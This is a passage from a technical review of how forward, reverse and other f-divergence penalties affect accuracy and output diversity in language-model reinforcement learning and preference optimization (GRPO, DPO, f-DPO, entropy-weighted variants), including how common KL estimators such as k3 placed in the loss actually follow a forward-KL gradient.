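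Such gaps can arise even when every correct answer earns the same reward. Suppose one method succeeds 95% of the time and another 90%, and the model cannot tell in advance which attempts will fail, so it can only choose how often to use each method. Their average rewards differ by 0.05, which at β = 0.001 is enough to concentrate the model almost entirely on the first method under either penalty. A fully flexible model would drop the failed attempts and keep both methods, at odds of 95 to 90. The prediction that right-or-wrong rewards lead to a diverse optimum therefore depends on a flexibility that real models may lack.

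In experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy eventually collapsed under all five standard recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty and with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. Huang, Xu and Li propose Mesh Learning, which prompts the model with four different solution methods for each problem and adds a balancing term that penalizes unequal growth among them. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% with GRPO, 43.3% with the KL penalty, 40.0% with the Jensen–Shannon penalty and 56.7% with Mesh Learning. GRPO with the extra prompts but no balancing term still scored 43.3%, so the gain depended on that term. The balancing term is itself a forward KL from a uniform distribution over methods. It differs from the failed penalties mainly in its target, which is even progress across methods instead of closeness to the reference model.

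### Holding the target fixed

None of these experiments isolates the direction of the divergence, because each remedy changes the target or the reward. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) keeps the target fixed and varies only the divergence, using the α-divergence family. The target is the base model with all incorrect answers removed and the relative probabilities of correct ones unchanged. The α scale is reversed relative to the one in the DPH-RL experiments, so 0 is forward KL and values near 1 approach reverse KL.

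They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The training set had about 10,000 theorems and the test set had 200, so each test theorem is worth half a percentage point. The last column shows how varied the model's choice of proof commands was.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of proof commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 | 2.81 |
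| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8 | 88.0 | 2.64 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 2.65 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 2.62 |
| α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 | 2.52 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 2.34 |
| α = 0.99 | 70.6 | 82.5 | 1.70 |
| α = 0.999 (near reverse KL) | 71.7 | 81.5 | 1.57 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 1.64 |
| GRPO, reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 2.67 |

Raising α from 0.25 to 0.999 increased Pass@1 by almost 10 points but reduced the number of theorems proved at Pass@256 by 14. Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues argue the opposite. The α result is the strongest evidence in the dispute that direction itself matters, though it comes from one model and one task.

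Their own mathematics suggests a less direct conflict. The target gives wrong answers zero probability, so reverse KL is infinite for any model that ever makes a mistake, and they can only approach it. If A is the model's accuracy, the divergence splits into two parts:

(1 − A^α) / [α(1 − α)] + A^α × (the divergence between the model's correct answers and the target)

The first part penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes a distorted mix of correct ones. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the first part is 0.36 at α = 0, 0.65 at α = 0.5, about 3 at α = 0.9 and about 300 at α = 0.999, while the weight on the second part only falls from 1 to 0.7. Training near α = 1 is therefore almost the same as maximizing accuracy with no penalty, which explains why the last α row looks so similar to GRPO. The stated target still has the base model's variety, but the objective gives that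 variety almost no weight relative to accuracy.

Most of the lost coverage appears above α = 0.9; between α = 0 and α = 0.9, Pass@256 falls by only four theorems. Regularization strength affected coverage about as much as the full change of divergence did. Adding a reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.1 to GRPO raised its Pass@256 from 81.0 to 87.0, two theorems short of forward KL, with similar Pass@1. The forward-KL run only approximated forward KL, because the researchers capped each sample's score at 10 to keep training stable.

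The trained models were still far from the target, which never gives a wrong answer. Models that matched the target exactly would give the same results under every α, so the table shows how each divergence trades accuracy against variety when the fit is incomplete. It does not show whether the shortfall comes from the model's limited capacity or from the training path. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by raising α gradually during training. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at high α from the start, the training path would matter.

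### Direction in an incomplete fit

The direction of a KL penalty can also matter, though other changes can substitute for it. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and compared the two directions, using gradient estimates they prove are unbiased. Average accuracy on seven datasets was 42.3% with a forward-KL penalty and 36.4% with a reverse-KL penalty. The forward-KL run also kept a higher entropy for most of training. Adding a term that moves some probability from the most likely tokens to the rest raised accuracy with reverse KL to 42.5% and barely changed it with forward KL, at 42.4%.

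This suggests that forward KL helped mainly by keeping the model's probability spread across many options during training, which an entropy-like term can also do. The experiment does not directly test GX-Chen and colleagues' formulas, because its penalty compared next-token distributions instead of whole responses, and its reference model was a moving average of the model in training, so there was no fixed optimum.

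DPH-RL's results do not conflict with the theory either. On mastered prompts, the method fits the model to a fixed target, which is the starting model's correct answers. A perfect fit would preserve the variety of those answers under either direction. An imperfect fit can depend on the direction, which is consistent with the gain on Spider that Li and colleagues saw as they moved the divergence toward forward KL. But the theory gives reason not to assume that a forward-KL penalty would protect variety equally well when added to the reward on every prompt. When Lee and colleagues tried a version of this, the penalty raised Pass@256 by 1.3 points and left Pass@1 unchanged.

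## The case for intermediate divergences, including in preference optimization

In Kruszewski and colleagues' theorem-proving experiment, an intermediate divergence (α = 0.9) produced roughly half the Pass@1 gain of near-reverse KL, with less than a third of the Pass@256 loss. Results like this suggest that neither forward nor reverse KL is best in general, and that developers should choose a divergence based on the balance of quality and variety they want.

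### One target under four divergences

Go and colleagues argued for intermediate divergences in 2023 using f-DPG, their method for fitting a model to an explicit target distribution by scoring the model's own samples. Switching divergences changes only the score, so researchers can use f-DPG to compare divergences on the same target.

| Divergence | Score if 100 times likelier under the target than the model | Score if 100 times less likely |
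|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 100 | 0.01 |
| Reverse KL | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.9 | −0.68 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The Jensen–Shannon score rises slowly for responses the model produces too rarely, as the reverse KL score does, and never falls below −0.69 for those the model produces too often. A single unusual sample therefore has limited influence in either direction. (The Jensen–Shannon scores omit the factor of ½ in the usual definition, as do the preference-optimization formulas below.)

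Go and colleagues tested these four divergences on 13 tasks, mostly with a GPT-2 model of 117 million parameters. One target was the original model tilted toward positive sentiment. Training with reverse KL gave the most positive text and by far the lowest reverse KL, but it did not reduce the other three divergences and produced the least varied text. The other three objectives reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

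Another set of targets required a particular word. The rarest, "Wikileaks," had a frequency of about 8 in a million under the original model. Forward KL did worse than every alternative here, even when Go and colleagues measured success by forward KL. They suspect that noise in the scores is the cause. If 8 in a million texts contain the word, a text that does is 125,000 times more likely under the target than under the original model, so it scores 125,000 under forward KL and about 11 under Jensen–Shannon. Noise is probably not the full explanation, because forward KL still did worse when larger batches reduced the noise.

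No divergence was best in every case. Reverse KL did best at balancing the genders in biographies, apparently with some loss of variety, and total variation did poorly when the original model was already close to the target. But Jensen–Shannon was always on the frontier between alignment and diversity, meaning no other divergence beat it on both. The differences persisted in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

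Go and colleagues also tested a target with the same architecture as the model, so an exact match was possible. Training with reverse KL reduced variety early on, but the model later recovered it, as expected from GX-Chen and colleagues' argument about flexible models. Forward KL still lagged. Its weakness in these experiments therefore seems to come from the difficulty of optimizing it, and a method that estimates forward KL differently might not have this weakness.

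### From DPO to f-DPO

f-DPG needs an explicit target, but human preference data usually consist only of pairs of answers, a winner y_w and a loser y_l. The Bradley–Terry model connects such pairs to rewards by assuming that

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(R(y_w) − R(y_l)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m))

DPO uses the reward implied by the reverse-KL optimum, R(y) = β log u(y) + β log Z, where u(y) is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Since Z cancels between answers to the same prompt, the negative log-probability of the observed preferences becomes

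DPO loss = −log σ(β log u(y_w) − β log u(y_l))

This needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extended the derivation to other penalties, calling the result f-DPO. The penalty is now β Σ π_ref(y) f(u(y)). Raising π(y) slightly increases the reward term at the rate R(y) and the penalty at the rate β f′(u(y)). At the optimum, the difference between these rates must be the same for every answer, so

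R(y) = β f′(u(y)) + constant

The constant cancels between winner and loser as before, which leaves

f-DPO loss = −log σ(β f′(u(y_w)) − β f′(u(y_l)))

The derivation assumes that the optimum gives every answer positive probability. If a penalty allowed the optimum to give an answer zero probability, that answer's reward would include an extra term that does not cancel. f-DPO therefore excludes total variation and the plain chi-squared divergence. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition. For a smooth f whose slope has a limit at zero, the method works exactly when f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, even if f is not convex.

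The choice of f affects how much training can reduce the loss by raising the probability of the preferred response y_w, and how much by lowering the probability of the rejected response y_l. The last two columns give the margin f′(u(y_w)) − f′(u(y_l)) before it is multiplied by β.

| Penalty | f′(u) | Winner's ratio 100, loser's 1 | Winner's ratio 1, loser's 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
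| Forward KL | −1/u | 0.99 | 99 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.68 | 3.9 |

If the loser stays at its reference probability, raising the winner's probability cannot bring the margin above 1 under forward KL or 0.69 under Jensen–Shannon. Under both penalties, raising the winner further therefore reduces the loss very little, and training lowers the loss mainly by making the loser less likely.

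The same β also requires very different amounts of change under different divergences. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model must predict a preference with 90% probability, which takes a margin of 22. Under reverse KL, the winner's ratio must be about 3.5 billion times the loser's. Under forward KL, the loser only has to fall to about 4% of its reference probability if the winner stays at its own reference probability.

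### Alignment and diversity under f-DPO

Wang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They measured variety over 25 responses to each test prompt. Their α runs from 0 for reverse KL to 1 for forward KL, the opposite of Kruszewski and colleagues' scale. Accuracy is agreement with the preference data, and distinct word pairs are given as a share of all word pairs.

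| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

As usually described, reverse KL was the most accurate and least varied, while forward KL was the most varied and least accurate, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Jensen–Shannon was a less balanced compromise than its reputation suggests. Compared with reverse KL, it lost only 0.4 points of accuracy, but it gained only 8% of the difference in entropy between the two KL directions. The results do not form a smooth trade-off, since α = 0.5 beat α = 0.3 on both accuracy and variety.

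The table also has only one run per penalty. Since the same β requires such different changes under each divergence, some of the contrast may come from regularization strength. Comparing each divergence at several values of β would show whether reverse KL with a larger β can match the variety of the others.

In a separate test on film reviews, f-DPO obtained more reward at a given divergence from the reference than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even though PPO trained on the true reward. Wang and colleagues also proved that when the divergence between two models is small, their calibration errors are similar. In their experiments, calibration worsened during training, but less with a larger β.

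### When both answers become less likely

The loss depends on the margin between winner and loser, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely. This often happens in DPO training and is called probability displacement. Pipano and colleagues link it to the fact that the loss contains only answers from the dataset. The loss would be the same if the penalty applied only to those answers and ignored probability moved to other responses. Let c be the value of u at which f is lowest. If c is at most 1 and some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every dataset answer's, the optimum under this narrower penalty gives each dataset answer at most c times its reference probability. For DPO's f(u) = u log u, c is 1/e, or about 0.37.

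Pipano and colleagues therefore recommend functions with their minimum at 1 or above. Their method, SquaredPO, uses f(u) = ½(log u)², whose derivative is f′(u) = (log u)/u. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO.

But the position of the minimum cannot be the full explanation, because adding a multiple of u − 1 to f moves the minimum without changing the divergence or the f-DPO loss. For example, u log u − u + 1 gives exactly the DPO loss and has its minimum at 1. The shape of f′ seems a likelier cause. If the winner stays at its reference probability and the loser falls to a tenth of its own, the margin is 2.3 under DPO and 23 under SquaredPO. SquaredPO can therefore satisfy the same preference with a much smaller shift in probability.

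### Which direction DPO fits

DPO's derivation starts from a reverse-KL penalty, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes a loss of diversity to that penalty's mode-seeking behavior. But Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that DPO fits its target by forward KL. These claims are compatible because the reverse-KL penalty defines the target, while forward KL describes how the model is fitted to it.

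Ji and colleagues consider K answers to a prompt, all sampled from the starting model, and define two distributions over them. The reward distribution weights each answer y in proportion to exp(R(y)/β), and the model distribution weights it in proportion to π(y)/π_ref(y), where π is the trained model. Their generalized DPO loss is the cross-entropy between the two, with the expectation taken under the reward distribution. As K approaches infinity, its gradient approaches that of forward KL from the tilted target to the model. Their alternative, efficient exact optimization (EXO), swaps the two distributions, and its gradient approaches that of reverse KL, which reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also minimizes.

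The comparison of the methods on summarization used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries against the starting model's and against those that people had preferred in the dataset.

| Training | Wins against starting model (%) | Wins against preferred summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, preference pairs | 57.0 | 30.5 |
| EXO, preference pairs | 83.0 | 55.0 |
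| DPO, reward model | 70.0 | 41.0 |
| PPO, reward model | 77.0 | 52.0 |
| EXO, reward model | 88.5 | 64.0 |

In a sentiment task, the generalized DPO loss improved when K rose from 2 to 4 but got worse at 8, while EXO appeared to converge. Ji and colleagues take this as a sign that forward KL spreads the model's probability over low-quality answers between the target's peaks.

The theorem covers many answers with graded rewards, whereas ordinary DPO uses two answers and treats the winner as certain. A model can match any split between two answers, so the bell-curve argument for mode-seeking does not carry over directly to a single pair. EXO also changes how strongly each pair affects training. For pairs, it sets the winner's target share to 1 − ε instead of 1. If ε is 0.001 and the model gives the winner a share of 0.5, gradient descent raises the margin at a rate of 0.5 under DPO and 1.7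 under EXO. If that share is only 0.01, the rates are 0.99 and 0.11. EXO therefore concentrates on pairs where the model splits its share almost evenly and largely ignores those it ranks badly wrong, which could help if many of those labels are mistakes. The large gains in the table might come as much from this reweighting as from the direction of KL over whole responses.

In *f-PO*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024) turned the same idea into a family of losses that fit the optimal policy under any f-divergence, with DPO and EXO as special cases. They write the trained model first, so they call DPO's divergence reverse KL and EXO's forward KL, but their mathematics agrees with Ji and colleagues'. An α-divergence gave their best results, including a win rate of up to 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following and corrects for answer length. These experiments do not establish which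 divergence from the optimal policy is best, because the simplified loss for pairs does not in general preserve the original optimum, as *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) shows.

The argument also appears in work on image generation, where *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) treats DPO as minimizing forward KL and minimizes reverse KL instead.

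Other work applies f-divergences to a different pair of distributions, the preferred answers and the rejected ones. The minimum of the loss in *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) is the negative of the divergence between them, so training amounts to estimating that divergence. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) places three existing methods in this framework: KTO with total variation, BCO with Jensen–Shannon and KLDO with KL. f-DPO's results do not predict how these methods will behave, because the divergence in them does not penalize leaving the reference model or measure fit to a target.

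### On-policy samples and negative gradients

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) classify preference training methods by whether they sample new answers from the current model and whether they use a negative gradient, which explicitly lowers the probability of some answers.

| Method | Samples from the current model | Negative gradient |
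|---|---|---|
| PPO and REINFORCE | Yes | Yes |
| DPO and IPO | No | Yes |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the model's best answers | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers in a dataset | No | No |

They compared these approaches on small choice problems, synthetic language tasks and two public preference datasets. Methods with on-policy sampling or a negative gradient generally did better than methods with neither, and methods with both did better still. The advantage was greatest when the best answers were unlikely under the reference model. When the reference model already favored good answers, supervised fine-tuning on fixed data could work well.

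Their theory links both features to mode-seeking. They study a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and can represent any distribution over them. Supervised training raises the probability of every good answer, so the distribution changes slowly. On-policy reinforcement learning and some contrastive methods, which compare good answers with bad ones, can quickly concentrate probability on a subset of the good answers. With full data and unlimited computation, all the methods would reach the same optimum, so the difference is in speed.

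This could reconcile the two accounts of DPO. DPO's generalized loss approaches forward KL when each prompt has many graded answers, whereas with one winner and one loser it lowers the loser's probability, which Tajwar and colleagues associate with mode-seeking. A developer cannot predict how much variety DPO will preserve from its divergence alone, because the number of answers per prompt and their source also matter.

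### A separate weight on entropy

Another approach keeps the reverse-KL penalty but splits it into two parts:

KL(π || π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the model's responses, so it measures how unusual they are for the reference model. A KL penalty gives it and the entropy H(π) the same weight, β. Two groups independently proposed giving the entropy its own weight, γ:

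J(π) = average of R(y) under π + γ H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

This is the same as adding an entropy bonus of weight γ − β to the usual objective. The new optimum is proportional to the ordinary one raised to the power β/γ, so γ/β acts as a temperature on whole responses. Unlike raising the sampling temperature for each token, it keeps the ranking of complete responses. The same derivation as before gives a loss for pairs:

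−log σ(γ log [π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − β log [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)])

Setting γ equal to β recovers DPO. In existing code, the change means replacing one coefficient.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, raise γ because preference training exaggerates majority opinion. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer to another and the reference model gives the two equal probability. The Bradley–Terry rewards then differ by log 4. At β = 0.1, the optimal odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so the model gives the minority's answer 0.0001% of the time. Doubling γ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the odds to 1,024 to 1, and γ = 1 reduces them to 4 to 1, matching people's preferences.

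This exaggeration comes from dividing the rewards by a small β, as GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the optimal odds also implies. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, but the penalty alone would leave the odds at the reference model's 1 to 1. Standard DPO with β = 1 would also restore the 80–20 split, but it would tie the model more closely to the reference. The separate weight lets a developer preserve variety without that added constraint.

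Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with β = 0.1 and paired three measures of quality with three of diversity. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with higher sampling temperatures on all nine pairs, and beat every sampling method they tried on six. On the hardest grade-school mathematics problems, it outperformed DPO by 10% with 128 attempts per problem, although DPO did better on easy and medium problems. Setting γ slightly above β also improved both accuracy and calibration on multiple-choice questions.

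Full proportionality is not always desirable. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the dataset Slocum and colleagues used for chat, and much of this disagreement may be random error. A model that reproduced all of it would reproduce the errors too. Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values of γ worked best.

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, mostly lower γ instead. They show that even a bell curve fitted by reverse KL can sometimes cover two peaks and the valley between them, and that giving entropy less weight moves the curve onto one peak. They also applied their method, H-DPO, to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table shows average scores over three runs and output entropy at a sampling temperature of 1.

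| γ/β | Grade-school mathematics | Programming | Following instructions | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 59.9 | 0.98 |

The gains in mathematics are about as large as the variation between runs. Lowering γ reduced variety at a fixed temperature, but the resulting models still performed well at higher temperatures. After adjusting the temperature, Omura and colleagues found that models trained with a lower γ gave more varied answers than DPO-trained models at the same accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

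The best γ appears to depend on the difficulty of the problem and the number of attempts. Omura and colleagues improved Pass@k on grade-school math problems by lowering γ. Slocum and colleagues improved it by raising γ, but that result covers only math problems that the original model needed more than 64 attempts to solve, where trying unusual approaches is more valuable. In programming, Omura and colleagues also did better with a higher γ when k exceeded 100.

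### Whether the older rankings held

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 support only part of the 2023 ranking. Kruszewski and colleagues' results agree with f-DPG's on fitting a fixed target. When the divergence is used as a penalty, the order sometimes changed. Forward KL was the least accurate option in f-DPO, but in reinforcement learning it beat reverse KL in Zhang and Ba's search experiment and in the DPH-RL experiments, where other changes to the setup also helped.

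Jensen–Shannon's large advantage over forward KL did not appear in DPH-RL either, where each did better on some tests. The gap may have disappeared because DPH-RL computes forward KL from saved answers, which avoids the enormous scores that may have hurt forward KL's performance in f-DPG.

An intermediate penalty does not reliably prevent collapse either, as Huang, Xu and Li found with Jensen–Shannon. Image generation offers some support for alternative divergences. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which alternative divergences improved the trade-off between performance and diversity in diffusion models trained on fixed preference data.

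Yun, Kim and colleagues would change the objective itself before choosing a penalty. In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, they argue that the usual RLHF objective favors nearly deterministic models and that DPO inherits the problem. They instead treat preference data as evidence about a target language model and propose three ways to learn it, one of which minimizes reverse KL. They prove that all three approach the target as the data grow, without collapsing to a single answer. In their experiments, preference distillation gave the most consistent results, matching or outperforming RLHF and DPO.

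## Whether training code minimizes the direction it names

Researchers who compare forward and reverse penalties assume that the training code lowers the divergence the paper names. This assumption can fail in reinforcement learning. A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the KL divergence from the responses the model writes. Such an estimate can be correct on average but have the wrong gradient. In the best-known case, a penalty that developers call reverse KL has the gradient of forward KL.

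### Estimators and where they go

Take one position in a response, and let r = π_ref/π be the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the trained model's. In a 2020 blog post, the researcher John Schulman described three estimators of the reverse KL at that position:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The average of k1 over the model's own samples is the reverse KL by definition, but single values can be negative, which makes the estimate noisy. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r is Σ π × (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so the added term averages to zero and k3 also has the correct average. k3 is never negative and usually varies less than k1. k2 is never negative either, but its average only approximates the reverse KL.

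Developers can put the estimate in the reward or in the loss. OpenAI put k1 in the reward when it trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, while DeepSeek put k3 in the loss when it introduced GRPO. Training software handles the two differently. It treats a reward as a fixed number and makes a token less likely if a large penalty comes with it. It differentiates a loss term directly, holding the sampled text fixed. The true gradient needs both parts, because changing the model changes which tokens it samples as well as the estimate f(r) for each one:

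gradient of the average of f(r) = average of f(r) ∇log π + average of ∇f(r)

Putting the KL estimate in the reward gives only the first term on the right, and putting it in the loss gives only the second. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) uses this decomposition to work out what the common combinations of estimator and placement do.

### The gradient of k3 in the loss

For k1, the second term averages to zero, so the reward placement alone gives the correct gradient of reverse KL, the average of −log r ∇log π. For k3 in the loss, the reference model is fixed, so ∇r = −r ∇log π and

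∇k3 = −r ∇log π + ∇log π = (1 − r) ∇log π

Averaged over the model's samples, ∇log π is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. What remains is

−Σ π r ∇log π = −Σ π_ref ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref || π)

This is the gradient of forward KL. It equals the gradient of supervised training on tokens from the reference model, although the code never samples any. Zhang and Ba cite several 2025 papers that pointed this out, including *On a Few Pitfalls in KL Divergence Gradient Estimation for RL* by Tang and Munos. Shah and colleagues credit Tang and Munos with observing that k1 is a special case in which placing it in the reward is enough.

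The equivalence holds only at individual positions, on prefixes the trained model wrote, so it does not extend to forward KL over whole responses. If the model no longer uses some opening step, the penalty can still raise that step's probability, but it has no terms for what should follow.

The samples must also come from the current model's full distribution. When GRPO makes several updates from one batch, the later updates use text from a slightly older model, and the usual KL term does not correct for this. GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length, which moves the average slightly away from zero because a token can affect the response's length.

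Even under these conditions, the result holds only on average. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.001. Then r is 500, and nearly all of the gradient that would restore the token comes from the one sample in a thousand that contains it. Training rarely revisits the same long prefix many times, so most runs would never get that gradient. GRPO's penalty therefore probably protects rare options less well than one would expect from its average gradient.

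### A check with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The model has one parameter, the log odds of the first token, so ∇log π is 0.1 for the first token and −0.9 for the second. The reverse KL is 0.368 nats and has a gradient of 0.198, while the forward KL is 0.511 nats and has a gradient of 0.400.

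The ratio r is 0.556 for the first token and 5 for the second. With k3 in the loss, the average gradient is

0.9 × (1 − 0.556) × 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − 5) × (−0.9) = 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40

The table shows the same calculation for the other estimators and for r log r, whose average is the forward KL. A positive gradient means gradient descent moves the model back toward the reference.

| Estimator | Average value | Gradient, in the reward | Gradient, in the loss | Sum of both |
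|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.285 | −0.101 | 0.198 | 0.097 |
| k3 | 0.368 | −0.202 | 0.400 | 0.198 |
| r log r | 0.511 | −0.754 | 1.154 | 0.400 |

With k3 in the loss, a developer could easily miss the problem because the training log would show the correct reverse KL, 0.368, while the updates followed the gradient of forward KL. Using k2 in the loss gives the correct reverse-KL gradient, but its value is wrong.

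The mismatch has little effect while the model stays close to the reference. If the reference gives two outputs equal probability and the model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the reverse KL gradient is 0.097 and the forward KL gradient is 0.100. If the model gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the reverse gradient is 0.045 and the forward gradient is 0.49, about 11 times as large at the same β.

A baseline labelled "GRPO with reverse KL" may have had a forward-KL gradient at every token, depending on its code, so some runs that seem to show reverse KL failing to preserve diversity may instead show a weak, token-level forward penalty failing. Readers need to know both the estimator and where the code applies it to tell which. Even the name k3 can be misleading. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an option in the training library verl, called k3+, that reports the value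 of k3 but uses the gradient of k2.

### What the wrong gradient does to training

Shah and colleagues first compared the gradients with exact values in a small model of binary sequences. The gradient had little bias only with k1 in the reward, and it had the most with k3 in the reward. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with four values of β, from 0.05 to 1.

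| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Reverse KL over whole responses | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable at some settings |
| k3 | Reward | Reverse KL over whole responses minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

On average, using k1 in the loss should have the same effect as using no penalty. But it still adds noise, which Shah and colleagues suggest is why Llama became unstable at three of the four values of β.

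They attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to high bias and variance. The two-token example suggests a more specific cause. In that example, the gradient is −0.202, so the penalty pushes the model away from the reference. k3 is 2.39 for the model's less likely token and only 0.14 for its more likely one, and a penalty in the reward lowers the probability of whichever sampled token has the larger value.

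Models trained with either stable combination learned, but those trained with k1 in the reward performed better. At β = 0.05, their accuracy on mathematics tests was 6% higher for Qwen and 16% higher for Llama, in relative terms, than with k3 in the loss. On college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not in the training data, it was 19% higher for Qwen and 4% higher for Llama. The ranking was the same when Shah and colleagues trained on text from older versions of the model, a common way to keep hardware busy, even though all four combinations are then biased.

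Shah and colleagues conclude that developers should use unbiased gradients by default. But their comparison also changes the direction of the KL and whether the penalty covers whole responses or single tokens. The penalty's effective strength also differs, because the same β gives different gradients, and lower values of β worked better for both methods. The results are good evidence for k1 in the reward as a practical choice, but weaker evidence that lack of bias, or reverse KL itself, caused the improvement.

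Zhang and Ba recommend the opposite placement for long reasoning, with a token-level penalty in the loss and a corrected gradient. As in MiniLLM, the gradient of reverse KL over whole responses credits each token with its own log ratio and all later ones. The first token of a 5,000-token solution is therefore credited with all 5,000 log ratios, though it may barely affect most of them. Zhang and Ba find that including the later log ratios does not help when responses are long and rewards are reliable. Length might explain some of the disagreement, because Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments.

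### Reverse KL toward the starting model

Yao and colleagues also favor the whole-response gradient but find that GRPO needs the KL penalty kept out of the reward. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by the KL penalty. Dividing by their standard deviation cancels β, so even a tiny penalty becomes a full-strength training signal. When Yao and colleagues put the penalty in the reward, all three of their models collapsed. The main runs by Shah and colleagues avoided this problem because they used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

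Their method, FRPO, normalizes the original rewards, then subtracts β times the sum of k1 from the current token to the end of the response. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Pass@16 on AIME 2024 was 63.9% with FRPO, 53.1% with no penalty and 51.3% with the penalty in the loss. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the loss penalty scored higher than FRPO, 46.5% to 41.1%. If the loss penalty used k3, as GRPO code commonly does, then this too is partly a comparison of reverse KL with forward KL.

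Yao and colleagues also compared the two directions within FRPO, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Reverse KL generally did better, and they suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. With k3 estimators, reverse KL scored higher on five of six benchmarks, including MATH500 (84.8% against 75.6%). The exception was AIME 2025, where it scored 11.8% against forward KL's 18.9%.

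These results depend heavily on the estimator. When Yao and colleagues subtracted a running baseline from k3, reverse KL's score on MATH500 fell to 68.3%, below forward KL's 75.2%. Subtracting the baseline changed the score more than switching direction had.

FRPO's k3 gradients are also doubtful. The k3 variant replaces k1 with k3 in the sum and treats the result as a fixed number, like a reward. At the current token, this drops the part of the gradient that comes from differentiating k3, the same omission that preceded collapse in Shah and colleagues' experiments. The FRPO paper gives two formulas for a forward k3. If the code also treats them as fixed numbers, both push the model away from the reference in the two-token example, with gradients of −0.35 and −0.05. The k1 version of reverse KL has the correct gradient, but the k3 comparison probably tests neither forward nor reverse KL.

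### Forward KL toward the previous policy

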